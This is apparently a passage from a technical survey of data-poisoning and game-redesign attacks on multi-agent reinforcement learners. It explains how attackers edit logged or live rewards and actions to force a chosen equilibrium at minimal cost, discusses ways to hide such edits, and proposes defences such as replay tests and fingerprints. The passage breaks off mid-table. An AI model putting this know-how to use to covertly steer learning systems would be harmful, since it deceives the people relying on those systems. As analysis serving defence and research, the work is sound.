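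Conflict between the learners can still change the total cost of the attack, because it changes learner 2's rewards. Suppose learner 1 keeps the payoffs in the table, and learner 2 always receives either the same reward as learner 1 or its negative. With one record of each joint action and the same target, the attack costs nothing if the learners share rewards and 4.2 if their rewards are opposed. Swapping the table's two columns reverses these costs. As with promised payments, conflict lowers the cost for some games and targets and raises it for others.

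### How the cost grows

In a one-period game, the attacker has to close a dominance gap for each learner $i$ and each combination $a_{-i}$ of the others' actions. Writing $d_i(a_{-i})$ for the gap and $N_{\min}$ for the smallest number of records of any joint action, Wu and colleagues prove that the lowest possible attack cost $C^*$ satisfies

$$C^*\ \ge\ N_{\min}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{a_{-i}}d_i(a_{-i}).$$

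This bound is exact if every joint action has the same number of records and rewards are unbounded. The attacker then raises the target action's reward by the gap. If rewards are bounded, the attacker may have to raise the target action's reward to $b$ and then lower the rewards of any alternatives that are still too close.

Poisoning a game with several periods always requires at least as much change to the data as poisoning its last period alone. It can require less than poisoning each period separately, because one change may help in two periods. If the target action leads to a state that the alternatives don't reach, raising the reward in that state also makes the earlier action more attractive. This advantage disappears if the learners consider it plausible that every next state is equally likely whatever anyone does, since no action then reliably leads to a better state.

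Wu and colleagues also bound how far the required change to the rewards can exceed the sum. If the learners have no uncertainty about rewards, the excess is at most $2bnH|S|N_{\max}$, where $N_{\max}$ is the largest number of records of any joint action in one state and period. The attacker can raise everyone's reward for the target joint action to $b$ in every state. The learners then expect the same future reward whichever state they reach next, so the attacker can treat each period separately. For a fixed number of records per joint action, the bound grows only in proportion to the number of learners.

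The cost of closing the gaps can grow much faster. In the paper's worst case, every learner has always received $-b$ for its target action and $b$ for anything else, and the data suggest that every next state is equally likely. Each gap is then $2b+2\rho+\iota$, and with $A$ actions per learner the cost is at least

$$H\,|S|\,N_{\min}\,n\,A^{n-1}(2b+2\rho+\iota).$$

The factor $A^{n-1}$ is the number of combinations of the other learners' actions, and $n$ is the number of learners. Suppose there is one state and one period, with two actions per learner, $b=1$, a margin of 0.1, no uncertainty and one record of each joint action. For each comparison, the attacker raises the target action's reward from −1 to 1 and lowers the alternative's from 1 to 0.9, a total change of 2.1.

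| Learners | Records in the log | Rewards in the log | Attack cost | Cost per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 8.4 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 8 | 24 | 25.2 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 32 | 160 | 168 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10,240 | 10,752 | 1.05 |

The total change to the rewards grows exponentially, but so does the size of the log. A log with one record of each joint action contains $nA^n$ rewards, and the attacker has to close $nA^{n-1}$ gaps. This example always has two rewards for each gap, so the average change per reward stays at 1.05. In any game, this average can't exceed $2b$, the largest possible change to a single reward.

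Whether the exponential total protects the learners depends on how the attacker gains access. Someone who has broken into the database can rewrite 10,240 numbers almost as easily as 8. But an attacker who has to bribe people in proportion to each change would pay in proportion to the total.

The attack's cost can be high even in games that weren't designed to be difficult. If all rewards are drawn uniformly at random between $-b$ and $b$, and the data contain one record per joint action, Wu and colleagues calculate an expected cost of at least $nA^{n-1}b/6$. For ten learners with two actions each and $b=1$, this lower bound is about 853. They suggest that future work consider other goals for the attacker, such as a unique Nash equilibrium.

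In the ten-learner worst case, an outsider who paid only for the outcome that occurred would pay 21, including the margin, rather than 10,752.

### Missing records

The attack requires the log to contain every joint action in every state and period, which is a demanding condition for a large group. Twenty learners with two actions each have more than a million joint actions, and competent players would probably never have tried most of them.

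An example in Wu and colleagues' slides shows how a gap in the log can block the attack. The log has 4, 10 and 2 records of three joint actions, but none of the fourth, which is the target. The attacker can lower all the recorded rewards to $-b$. But a cautious learner may assume that an unrecorded joint action also has a reward of $-b$, and the attacker has no record of the target to edit. The attacker therefore can't make the target's reward higher than the others by any margin.

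The same researchers later described full coverage as a strong assumption. In *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games*, Wu and colleagues dropped that assumption for two-player zero-sum games by aiming for a unique Nash equilibrium instead of dominance.

### What a defender can check

The attack also assumes that the attacker can edit every learner's rewards. In the worst case above, the attacker has to change all 10,240 rewards. Because the problem can be solved separately for each learner, an attacker who can edit only one learner's rewards can still make that learner's target action dominant, but cannot directly influence the others.

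Wu and colleagues knew of no defences against reward poisoning for groups of learners trained offline when they wrote the paper. The defences they cite for single learners assume that the attacker can alter only a limited part of the data. Without such a limit, a defender who has only the log would struggle to detect careful poisoning, because the poisoned log could be a genuine log of a different game.

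The attack that changes the data least may still leave a recognisable pattern, because it gives the target only the lead it needs. In one of the paper's experiments, two players benefit if both volunteer for a shared project, and the attacker wants neither to volunteer. In every second-period comparison that the attack changed, not volunteering leads by 0.01 after rounding. A genuine log would rarely contain so many identical leads. An attacker could hide the pattern by varying the leads, which would require slightly larger changes to the data.

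Information from outside the log is more useful. A protected copy, or a cryptographic fingerprint taken when the records were made, would reveal any later edit, but not false rewards that bribed players had reported from the start. To catch those, the defender would have to replay some of the joint actions and compare the resulting rewards with the logged ones.

Replaying only the target isn't enough to detect the poisoning, because the attacker can often close a gap by lowering the alternative's reward instead of raising the target's. With two actions and equal numbers of records, this takes the same total change to the logged rewards. The learners then receive exactly the rewards they expected from the log, and they see no evidence that another action would have earned more.

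The defender should therefore also test what happens when one learner at a time departs from the target. For ten learners with two actions each in a one-period game, this means replaying 11 joint actions rather than all 1,024. If any learner does better by departing, its target action isn't dominant and the log is wrong. The test can miss an attack whose target is a real but poor equilibrium, as in the volunteering game, where a player gains nothing by volunteering alone.

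## Installing a single Nash equilibrium

The replay test in the previous section compares the target only with joint actions in which one learner deviates from it. An attacker that aims for a strict equilibrium instead of dominance can limit itself to the same comparisons, so it doesn't have to change payoffs for joint actions in which several learners deviate at once.

If two learners have ten actions each, each learner has nine alternatives to its target action. A strict equilibrium requires the target action to earn a higher reward than each alternative when the opponent plays its own target action, which gives 18 inequalities. Dominance requires the same for each of the opponent's ten actions, which gives 180. In a Markov game, the inequalities apply in every state and period, so with ten states and ten periods, a strict equilibrium requires 1,800 inequalities and dominance requires 18,000.

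However, other equilibria may remain, as (A, A) did after the 4-unit attack on the first two-learner game. This is not a problem if the learners' interests are directly opposed.

### Why a zero-sum game has no rivals

In a two-player zero-sum game, learner 1's payoffs also determine learner 2's. Let $R(a_1,a_2)$ be learner 1's gain, $(x,y)$ the target and $v$ the gain at the target. The target is a strict equilibrium if

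$$R(a_1,y)\ <\ v\ <\ R(x,a_2)\qquad\text{for every } a_1\ne x \text{ and } a_2\ne y.$$

Now take any coarse correlated equilibrium of this game.

1. Learner 1 could always play $x$. It would get $v$ whenever learner 2 played $y$, and more than $v$ otherwise. Its average in the equilibrium is therefore at least $v$.
2. Learner 2 could always play $y$, and learner 1 would then get at most $v$. So learner 1's average is also at most $v$, which makes it exactly $v$.
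3. If learner 2 sometimes played anything other than $y$, learner 1 could average more than $v$ by always playing $x$. It would gain by switching, which can't happen in an equilibrium. So learner 2 always plays $y$.
4. By the same reasoning, learner 1 always plays $x$.

Every Nash equilibrium and every correlated equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium, so the proof rules out other equilibria of all three kinds, including randomized ones. Wu and colleagues prove the converse in *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games*, showing that if a pure joint action is a zero-sum game's only Nash equilibrium, it must be strict. Uniqueness therefore already requires strictness, and the attacker adds only the margin.

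The same steps bound how often no-regret learners depart from the target. If every inequality holds by a margin $\iota$, the share of rounds in which learner 1 departs plus the share in which learner 2 departs is at most the sum of their average regrets divided by $\iota$. For example, if the margin is 0.1 and each learner's average regret is 0.001, the two shares add up to at most 2%.

This is the clearest case so far in which opposed interests reduce what the attacker must change. If each player has ten actions, the inequalities involve only the 19 payoffs in the target's row and column, so the attacker can ignore the other 81 in the table.

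The total change may still be larger than for learners who receive the same payoffs. In the invented table below, the attacker wants both learners to play X, and learner 2 receives either the same payoff as learner 1 or its negative. One number sets both learners' payoffs, so each change counts once.

| Learner 1's payoff | Learner 2 plays X | Learner 2 plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| Learner 1 plays X | 2 | 1 |
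| Learner 1 plays Y | 0 | $d$ |

If the learners are opponents, learner 2 gains 1 by leaving the target, so making it prefer to stay by a margin of 0.1 takes a payoff change of 1.1, whatever $d$ is. If the learners share payoffs, the target is already a strict equilibrium, and the change needed depends on $d$. At $d=0.5$, no change is needed. At $d=3$, (Y, Y) is also an equilibrium, and making a learner prefer to leave it by the same margin takes a change of 2.1. Conflict between the learners removes the need to eliminate rival equilibria, but it can increase the change needed to make the target an equilibrium.

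The result covers only two players. Any game between two learners can be turned into a three-player zero-sum game by adding a player who has a single action and whose payoff is the negative of the learners' combined payoff. The added player can't influence the game, so any equilibria other than the intended one remain.

A short argument extends the result to polymatrix games, which consist of separate two-player games, provided that all players' payoffs always add up to zero. In these games, if every player mixes its strategies from two equilibria in the same proportions, the result is also an equilibrium. If a second equilibrium existed alongside a strict one, mixing in a tiny amount of the second would therefore create a new equilibrium very close to the strict one. But that close to a strict equilibrium, every player still strictly prefers its original action, so no other equilibrium can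 exist there.

Uniqueness may also help the attacker predict how quickly learners reach the target. According to *On the Uniqueness of Nash Equilibria in Multiagent Matrix Games* (2024), several proofs that learning algorithms converge quickly in zero-sum games rely on a unique equilibrium.

### Poisoning the log of a zero-sum game

Wu and colleagues use the uniqueness result to poison a log like the one in the previous section. Each record now contains a single reward, which learner 1 receives and learner 2 loses. The learners compute a Markov perfect equilibrium, meaning that their actions form a Nash equilibrium in every state and period, even in states they never reach. In place of dominance, the attacker requires

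$$Q_h\big(s,(a_1,\pi_{2,h}^\dagger(s))\big)+\iota\ \le\ Q_h\big(s,\pi_h^\dagger(s)\big)\ \le\ Q_h\big(s,(\pi_{1,h}^\dagger(s),a_2)\big)-\iota$$

for every state $s$, period $h$ and alternative action. $Q_h$ is learner 1's immediate reward plus what it expects in later periods if both learners play the equilibrium there. Once the attacker has made the target the only equilibrium in later periods, it knows what that future reward is, so it can again treat $Q_h$ as linear in the recorded rewards.

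As with dominance, the attacker must satisfy the inequalities for every plausible estimate of $Q_h$, and the problem can be written as a linear program. If the attacker overestimates the learners' uncertainty, the attack still works but changes more than it needs to.

The main practical gain is that the log has to contain only the joint actions in which at least one learner plays its target action. For two learners with ten actions each, that means 19 joint actions in each state and period rather than all 100. The attack works whatever the learners assume about the rest, but it also fails if the target joint action itself is missing from the log.

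The same fact helps a defender. If the defender treats the joint action the learners ended up with as the possible target, the replay test covers all 19 joint actions that matter to the attack.

A zero-sum log also limits the attacker to a smaller margin, because a high reward for learner 1 at the target would drive learner 2 away. The attacker does best to set learner 1's reward to 0 at the target, $-b$ when learner 1 deviates and $b$ when learner 2 deviates, so that each learner loses only $b$ by deviating. In a one-period game, the margin can therefore be at most $b-2\rho$, where $\rho$ is the learners' uncertainty about each average reward, compared with $2b-2\rho$ for dominance with separate rewards.

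For longer games, Wu and colleagues prove that an attack exists if $\rho\le(b-\iota)/(4H)$, where $H$ is the number of periods. With $b=1$ and a margin of $\iota=0.1$, the condition allows an uncertainty $\rho$ of up to 0.225 for one period and 0.0225 for ten. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since an attack on a one-period game remains possible up to 0.45.

The first experiment uses rock-paper-scissors, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The log contains one record for each of five joint actions, and the attacker wants both players to choose rock. The table shows learner 1's rewards before and after the attack.

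| | Learner 2 plays rock | Learner 2 plays paper | Learner 2 plays scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner 1 plays rock | 0 | −1, changed to 0.01 | 1 |
| Learner 1 plays paper | 1, changed to −0.01 | No record | No record |
| Learner 1 plays scissors | −1 | No record | No record |

The attack cost is 2.02, whereas it would be 4 with the standard construction, which puts 0 at the target and the extreme rewards around it. Dominance isn't possible with this log because it is missing four joint actions.

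If the log contained one record of each of the nine joint actions, making rock dominant for both players would have a minimum attack cost of 4.02. Rock would have to earn more than paper even when the opponent plays scissors, and more than scissors even when the opponent plays paper. The attacker would have to turn paper's win against rock into a loss, whichever player chose paper, and adjust two other rewards slightly. Making rock the strict equilibrium would still have an attack cost of 2.02 and would still leave no other equilibrium. This attack cost is about half as large because the attacker can rely on the learners' opposed interests.

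The second experiment uses matching pennies, which has the same structure as a penalty kick. Each player chooses heads or tails. Learner 1's rewards are random, between 0 and 1 when the choices match and between −1 and 0 when they don't. The attacker wants both players to choose heads. Wu and colleagues compare three attacks on logs with $n$ records of each joint action:

| Average attack cost | $n=1$ | $n=10$ | $n=100$ |
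|---|---|---|---|
| Strict equilibrium, smallest change | 1.06 | 9.09 | 99.47 |
| Strict equilibrium, standard construction | 2.12 | 16.08 | 250.46 |
| Dominance | 2.06 | 18.31 | 198.38 |

The dominance attack changes the rewards by about twice as much in total, but this probably reflects how the two methods count changes. With many records, the average reward is about 0.5 for a match and −0.5 for a mismatch. To keep learner 2 from switching to tails, the attacker can raise learner 1's average reward for heads against tails to 0.51, a change of about 1.01 per record. The same edit makes heads dominant for both players, since learner 1 now also prefers heads when learner 2 plays tails, by 0.51 to 0.5. So dominance should require almost the same total change here if each edit to the shared reward counts once. The total doubles if the attacker edits each learner's rewards separately and counts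 both edits, as in the dominance attack of the previous section. Rock-paper-scissors is therefore better evidence that dominance requires larger changes.

### Random targets and chosen values

Attackers who rewrite a log can't install an exact random equilibrium. Wu and colleagues explain that the probabilities in such an equilibrium depend on the exact payoffs, so learners with even slightly different estimates would play differently. In ordinary matching pennies, each player chooses heads half the time. If the players believe that matching on heads pays 1.2 rather than 1, each chooses heads about 47.6% of the time. This difference may not matter to an attacker who only needs the players to come close to 50%.

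An attacker doesn't have this problem if it controls the game's actual rewards and can tell the players exactly what they are. *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2023) studies this case for two-player zero-sum games. The outsider, who may be a benevolent designer or an adversary, chooses a pure or random target and a range for the game's value, then looks for the smallest change to the rewards that makes the target the only Markov perfect equilibrium and puts the value in that range. The value is what learner 1 earns on average in equilibrium.

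A random target is possible only if, in each state, both players randomise over the same number of actions. The table below shows what goes wrong otherwise. Learner 2 plays left and right equally often, and learner 1 is supposed to use all three of its actions.

| Learner 1's payoff | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | −1 |
| Middle | −1 | 1 |
| Bottom | 2 | −2 |

All three actions give learner 1 an average payoff of 0, so it is willing to mix them. It can keep learner 2 indifferent between left and right by playing top and middle half the time each, by playing middle two-thirds of the time and bottom one-third, or by any blend of the two. The attacker can't single out one of these mixtures, because learner 2's two actions impose too few conditions to fix three probabilities.

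Even if both players use the same number of actions, the conditions for an equilibrium don't guarantee that it is the only one. If every payoff in a two-by-two game is 0, playing each action half the time is an equilibrium, but so is every other pair of strategies. The smallest change that satisfies the conditions can produce a game like this. Wu and colleagues' method, Relax And Perturb, therefore first drops the uniqueness requirement and solves a convex problem with linear constraints, which standard software can do efficiently. It then adds a random perturbation, as small as the attacker likes, that keeps the target as an equilibrium and eliminates the others. In the all-zero example, adding a tiny multiple of the payoffs from matching pennies is enough.

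Choosing the game's value can be useful even when the attacker doesn't want to change anyone's behaviour. In matching pennies, suppose the attacker wants learner 1 to gain 0.2 per round on average while both learners keep choosing heads half the time. The attacker can do this by adding 0.2 to learner 1's payoff in every cell and subtracting the same amount from learner 2's. The total change is 0.8, the smallest that works. A defender who monitored only the learners' choices would see nothing unusual.

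This attack requires the attacker to keep altering the payoffs that players receive in every round. If the target is a pure strategy profile, the attacker can usually avoid this by changing only the payoffs for deviating from it.

### Payoffs from a short list

In *The Game Changer Problem*, Han and colleagues require every payoff in the new game to come from a fixed list, such as five employee grades or whole numbers of gold coins. They point out that an attack using only values on the list may be harder to detect than one that introduces strange values. For example, a reward of 0.01 would look odd in a log of wins, losses and draws.

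A zero-sum game needs at least three values on the list. Learner 1 must receive more at the target than when it departs and less than when learner 2 departs, so the three payoffs differ. Three values are also enough, because the attacker can use the middle one for the target, the lowest for learner 1's departures and the highest for learner 2's. In a zero-sum game with one state and only wins and losses, no attacker can make a pure target the only equilibrium. Rock-paper-scissors also has draws, so the attack is possible there, but restricting the rewards to −1, 0 and 1 raises the attack's cost from 2.02 to 4.

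Han and colleagues illustrate the method with a two-by-two game whose allowed payoffs are −1, 0, 1 and 2. The attacker wants the players to choose the top-left cell.

| Learner 1's payoff | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 | 2 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 |

Learner 2 already prefers left when learner 1 plays top, because right would cost it 2. But if learner 2 plays left, learner 1 gets 0 from either action. The attacker has to break that tie, and the possible payoffs for the target cell are few enough to check one at a time:

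- At −1, the bottom-left payoff would have to be lower still, and the list contains nothing lower.
- At 0, the attacker lowers the bottom-left payoff from 0 to −1, for a total cost of 1.
- At 1, the attacker changes only the target cell, again for a total cost of 1.
- At 2, the top-right payoff would have to be above 2, which the list doesn't allow.

In McMahan and colleagues' terms, the two solutions have the same offline cost but different online costs. Raising the target's payoff affects every round, while lowering the bottom-left payoff matters only when learner 1 departs.

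The general algorithm works the same way. For each possible target payoff, it moves every other payoff to the nearest allowed value. It then lowers any payoff in the target's column that is too high to the allowed value just below the target's, and raises any payoff in the target's row that is too low to the allowed value just above the target's. The algorithm adds up the changes for each target payoff and keeps the result with the smallest total.

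Han and colleagues use dynamic programming to reuse earlier totals instead of starting from scratch for each candidate. The algorithm goes through the target's possible payoffs from highest to lowest. Whenever the target drops by one step, every payoff in its column that the algorithm has already lowered to accommodate it must drop by one step too. The algorithm updates their combined cost with a single multiplication. For $|\Omega|$ allowed values and $|\mathcal A|$ joint actions, the running time is proportional to $(|\Omega|+|\mathcal A|)\log|\Omega|$.

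The result is exactly optimal because the allowed payoffs form a finite list, so the smallest possible margin is the step to the next value. With continuous payoffs, an attacker could always lower the attack's cost slightly by choosing a smaller margin. Han and colleagues tested the algorithm on random games with six actions per player and ten allowed payoffs. Its costs matched those of a slower integer program, and a search for all Nash equilibria found only the target in every trial.

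### Larger groups

With more than two players, or with payoffs that don't add up to zero, Han and colleagues return to making each learner's target action dominant. In these games a strict equilibrium may not be the only equilibrium, and they note that it is difficult to tell whether a general game has a unique Nash equilibrium. Dominance guarantees uniqueness without a search, and it also rules out every other correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium. The attacker needs only two allowed payoffs, giving each learner the higher one whenever it plays its target action and the lower one whenever it doesn't.

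This certainty can require unnecessary changes, as another of their examples shows. Each cell gives learner 1's payoff, then learner 2's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 3 | 0, 2 |

Left is dominant for learner 2, and learner 1's best response to it is top. So (top, left) is already the only equilibrium, and an attacker with that target doesn't have to do anything. But if learner 2 played right, learner 1 would get 0 from either action, so top isn't strictly dominant. If the allowed payoffs are 0, 1, 2 and 3, an attacker who wants top to be strictly dominant has to raise learner 1's payoff for top against right from 0 to 1.

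The example suggests a compromise for larger groups, making the target dominant for one learner at a time. The first learner's target action must be best whatever the others do. The second learner's must be best whenever the first follows the target, the third's whenever the first two do, and so on. The target is then the only coarse correlated equilibrium, because no-regret learners would give up their other actions in the same order. For ten learners with two actions each, this requires 1,023 comparisons, about a fifth as many as full dominance. The attacker can also choose the order that needs the smallest changes. But each learner may have to wait for those before it to settle, so the group could take much longer to reach the target.

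Han and colleagues' algorithm for general games works on the full payoff table, so its running time grows exponentially with the number of players. They regard this as unavoidable. *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (2026) designs games for any number of players by gradient-based optimisation, which improves the payoffs in small steps. The method requires a convex set of equilibria, so it uses correlated and coarse correlated equilibria instead of Nash equilibria.

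## Changing payoffs while the learners play

An attacker who rewrites a log or publishes a new payoff table makes all its changes before the learners act on them. An attacker positioned between the learners and the game can instead wait to see what the learners do each round, then alter only the payoffs they are about to receive. Its cost depends only on the joint actions that occur, so it is an online cost rather than an offline one, in the terms of the first section. Because learners try many joint actions before they settle, the attacker can't avoid some cost, but it may be able to keep the total sublinear in the number of rounds.

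### Redesigning the game

*Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing* (Ma, Wu and Zhu, 2021) gives a simple way to do this. The attacker, who may also be a benevolent designer, faces $M$ no-regret learners, each of which sees only its own payoff and not the others' actions. The attacker makes each learner's target action dominant by changing only the payoffs away from the target. If this works, the learners play the target in almost every round, so the attacker rarely changes a payoff.

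Ma and colleagues write the recipe in losses. In payoffs, with $v_i$ for learner $i$'s original payoff at the target and $d(a)$ for the number of learners who play their target action in the joint action $a$, it is

$$r_i(a)=\begin{cases} v_i+\left(1-\dfrac{d(a)}{M}\right)\rho & \text{if } i \text{ plays its target action},\\[2mm] v_i-\dfrac{d(a)}{M}\,\rho & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The number $\rho$ sets the size of the changes. Each $v_i$ must lie within the allowed payoff range, at least $\rho$ from either end, which is why the paper calls this the interior design.

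Suppose $k$ of the other learners keep to the target. If learner $i$ does too, then $d(a)=k+1$, and otherwise $d(a)=k$. Keeping to the target raises learner $i$'s payoff by $(1-1/M)\rho$ for every $k$, so the target action is dominant by a constant margin. Relative to their target payoffs, the departing learners lose in total what the remaining learners gain, so if the target payoffs add up to zero, the redesigned game is zero-sum.

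In the volunteer's dilemma, one of the paper's examples, three players each decide whether to volunteer for a cause that benefits everyone. A volunteer gets 0. A player who doesn't volunteer gets 1 if somebody else does and −10 if nobody does. In every pure equilibrium, some players free-ride on the rest, but the designer wants all three to volunteer. With $\rho=1$, one player's payoffs change as follows.

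| Other volunteers | Volunteer, before | Volunteer, after | Don't volunteer, before | Don't volunteer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2/3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | −1/3 |
| 0 | 0 | 2/3 | −10 | −10 |

The formula alone would put 0 in the bottom right cell. Ma and colleagues add a rule that keeps the original payoff wherever it already favours the target more strongly than the formula's value does. This lowers the attack cost but can make a zero-sum game no longer zero-sum.

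The formula requires only the target payoffs and the number of learners who have departed from the target actions, so the attacker can calculate each payoff when it is due. With ten learners and two actions each, the attacker calculates ten payoffs per round. An attacker who wants to make the target actions dominant in a fixed dataset may have to change all 10,240 payoffs.

### Where the bounds come from

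Each departure costs a learner at least $(1-1/M)\rho$, and its total regret limits how many such losses it can accumulate. A learner with regret $R$ therefore departs at most $MR/((M-1)\rho)$ times. Adding this up over $M$ learners gives

$$\text{rounds off target}\ \le\ \frac{M^2}{(M-1)\rho}\,R .$$

If regret grows like $T^\alpha$ over $T$ rounds, with $\alpha$ below 1, the learners play the target in all but $O(MT^\alpha)$ rounds. In each of the remaining rounds, the attacker changes at most $M$ payoffs, each by no more than the width of the allowed range. If the attack cost is the sum of these changes, it is $O(M^2T^\alpha)$. The paper's general bound is $O(M^{1+1/p}T^\alpha)$, where a larger $p$ gives more weight to the largest change in a round.

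If the three volunteers play a million rounds and each has a regret of 1,000, each departs at most 1,500 times, so at most 4,500 rounds are off target. Payoffs in this game span 11 units, which limits the total change to 148,500, or about 0.15 per round. With ten players and the same regret, the limit is about eight times higher. It rises steeply with the number of players, but polynomially rather than exponentially. The limit is the same whether the players' interests conflict or coincide, because it depends only on the payoff range and on how far the target payoffs are from the ends of that range.

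### A target at the edge of the range

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the attacker wants player 1 to choose rock and player 2 to choose paper. Player 1 then loses every round. Since −1 is already the lowest payoff, the attacker can't make player 1's other moves worse than losing with rock, so it has to raise player 1's payoff for rock against paper in every round.

Ma and colleagues solve this with a change that fades. They mix two games. In one, the target pays both players 0 and is dominant. In the other, player 1 gets −1 and player 2 gets 1 whatever they do. The weight on the game with the dominant target in round $t$ is

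$$w_t=t^{\,\alpha+\varepsilon-1},\qquad 0<\varepsilon<1-\alpha .$$

With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=0.3$, the weight falls from 1 in the first round to 0.25 in round 1,000 and 0.04 in round ten million. By then, the attacker is changing very little, but rock is still player 1's best choice against paper, with a payoff of −0.96 compared with −0.98 for either alternative.

The weight must shrink to keep the attack cost sublinear, but if it shrinks too fast, the learners can ignore the margin without accumulating much regret. The weights above add up to roughly $T^{\alpha+\varepsilon}$, which grows faster than the learners' regret of $T^\alpha$. The learners are off target in $O(MT^{1-\varepsilon})$ rounds, and the extra cost of the rounds on target grows like $T^{\alpha+\varepsilon}$. The best balance in theory is $\varepsilon=(1-\alpha)/2$. For $\alpha=0.5$, both quantities grow like $T^{3/4}$,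 compared with $T^{1/2}$ for the interior design. Over a million rounds, that is about 32,000 instead of 1,000, ignoring constant factors.

A payoff of −0.96 would look strange in rock-paper-scissors, so the attacker can report only wins and losses, drawn at random with probabilities that make them average to the intended payoff. The two players' results don't have to cancel out, so players who compared results might find that both were told they had won the same round.

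### Simulations on four games

Ma and colleagues tested the method on learners that used EXP3.P, a standard no-regret algorithm for players who see only their own payoffs. Two of the games were described above. In the prisoner's dilemma, a mafia boss wants both suspects to stay silent. In the tragedy of the commons, two farmers can each graze up to 15 sheep on a shared pasture, and the price per sheep falls as the total rises. In equilibrium they graze 12 each. The target is 10 each, which would earn them more.

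| Game | On target, 10,000 rounds | On target, 10 million rounds | Cost per round, 10,000 rounds | Cost per round, 10 million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer's dilemma | 60% | 98% | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| Tragedy of the commons | 41% | 98% | 9.4 | 0.5 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 85% | 99% | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, fading change | 34% | 88% | 1.7 | 0.40 |

The figures are averages over five trials, and the costs aren't comparable between games because the payoffs have different scales. In rock-paper-scissors, using only wins and losses gave almost the same results as using the exact payoffs. The cost in that game was lowest with $\varepsilon$ between 0.3 and 0.4, although the theory suggests 0.25.

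The total attack cost keeps growing even as the cost per round falls. In the volunteer's dilemma, the total rises from about 10,000 to about 500,000. The method also takes time. If the attacker had only 10,000 rounds, the farmers would have played the target actions less than half the time.

### When actions change the next state

All four games have a single state. In a Markov game, a departure can also lead the learners to a better state, and the attacker must then outweigh everything they earn there. Guanlin Liu and Lifeng Lai show in *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* how this can defeat the attack. They also consider an attacker who changes actions instead of rewards, so that a learner chooses one action and the environment carries out another.

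Changing only the learners' actions can fail even in a game with one state. In the paper's example, both learners receive 1 if both cooperate, 0.5 if only one does, and 0.1 if both defect. The attacker wants both to defect. It can replace any joint action with another, but the learners still receive at least 0.1. Mutual defection therefore can't beat the alternatives by a fixed margin unless the attacker sometimes replaces it with a joint action that gives the learners more. The attacker has to do this in a fixed share of the rounds when both learners defect, so the total amount of tampering grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

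Changing rewards would work in that game, but not in a two-step game that Liu and Lai build from it, where the target is to defect everywhere. In the first step, mutual defection gives a reward of 0.2 and leads to a poor state 90% of the time and a rich state 10% of the time. Any other joint action reverses these chances. In the second step, mutual defection gives a reward of 0.1 in the poor state and 0.9 in the rich one.

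If the attacker leaves the target's rewards alone, each learner expects

$$0.2+0.9\times0.1+0.1\times0.9=0.38$$

from the target. Suppose a learner cooperates in the first step instead, and the attacker cuts its immediate reward to 0, the lowest value allowed. The learner still expects $0.1\times0.1+0.9\times0.9=0.82$ from the second step. The attacker would have to make up the remaining 0.44 by changing rewards that the learners receive on target. The cheapest way is to lower the reward for defecting in the rich state by 0.55. Learners on target rarely reach that state, so this costs only 0.055 per learner per episode on average, but the expense never ends. An attacker who could set rewards far below 0 would have no difficulty, though such values would be easy to detect.

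Both proofs assume that the attack follows the same rule in every episode. Fading changes like those of Ma and colleagues would avoid the limit on action changes. The attacker could change the learners' actions to mutual cooperation in a shrinking share of the rounds where both defect, and half as often when only one defects. Defection would then stay dominant by a shrinking margin, and the total number of changes would grow sublinearly. Fading doesn't help in the two-step game, because the gap of 0.44 doesn't shrink.

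Liu and Lai also give conditions under which the attacker needs to change only actions or only rewards. Changing actions is enough if, in every state, some joint action is worse than the target for all the learners, because the attacker can use that action as a punishment. Changing rewards is enough if the target's reward in every state is larger than anything a learner could gain later by departing from the target.

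### Overriding actions and rewards together

An attacker who can change both actions and rewards doesn't need these conditions. In Liu and Lai's mixed attack, whenever a learner chooses an action other than the target, the attacker replaces it with the target action and sets the learner's reward to 0. The attacker doesn't interfere with learners who choose the target action.

The environment then always receives the target joint action, so no learner's choice affects the next state or another learner's reward. Each learner gets its usual reward at the target if it chooses its target action and 0 if it doesn't, and its future is the same either way. The game becomes a set of separate one-learner problems, so the attacker does not need to predict an equilibrium.

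If $m$ learners each have a regret of at most $R$, and the smallest reward at the target is $R_{\min}$, the attack cost is at most

$$\frac{2mR}{R_{\min}},$$

because each learner departs at most $R/R_{\min}$ times and each departure requires one changed action and one changed reward. This bound grows only in proportion to the number of learners, whereas the bound for redesign grows with the square. A departure in a redesigned game can alter everyone's payoff, but here it affects only the learner who departed.

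The attacker has to know the target policy, but not the rewards, the transition probabilities or the learning algorithms. Every learner must earn a positive reward under that policy. In a simulation of the two-step game over ten million episodes, the total amount of tampering grew linearly when the attacker changed only actions or only rewards, but sublinearly with the mixed attack.

Liu and Lai extend the attack to an attacker who knows what it wants but not which joint policy would achieve it. The attacker first explores the game by overriding every action, while giving all the learners the maximum reward, and then runs the mixed attack with the best policy it has found. If about $K^{2/3}$ of the $K$ episodes are exploratory, or 10,000 out of a million, the attack cost also grows like $K^{2/3}$. Liu and Lai tested this on three simulated robots that collect cans and compete for some of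 the reward. The attacker tried to maximise the first robot's reward in one test and to minimise the other two robots' rewards in another. It did nearly as well as an attacker who knew the right policy from the start.

Few attackers have enough control to override both a robot's actions and the feedback it receives on the results, and a robot that monitored its own movements would detect that its actions had been changed.

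### Steering with payments alone

In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023) study the opposite extreme, an outsider who can only add money. They ask whether the outsider can lead learners to a chosen equilibrium while its average payment falls to zero. Their scheme adapts Monderer and Tennenholtz's promised payments to learners who respond only to what they receive. In a one-state game with payoffs between 0 and 1, the outsider pays each learner as follows.

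| | Everyone else keeps to the target | Someone else departs |
|---|---|---|
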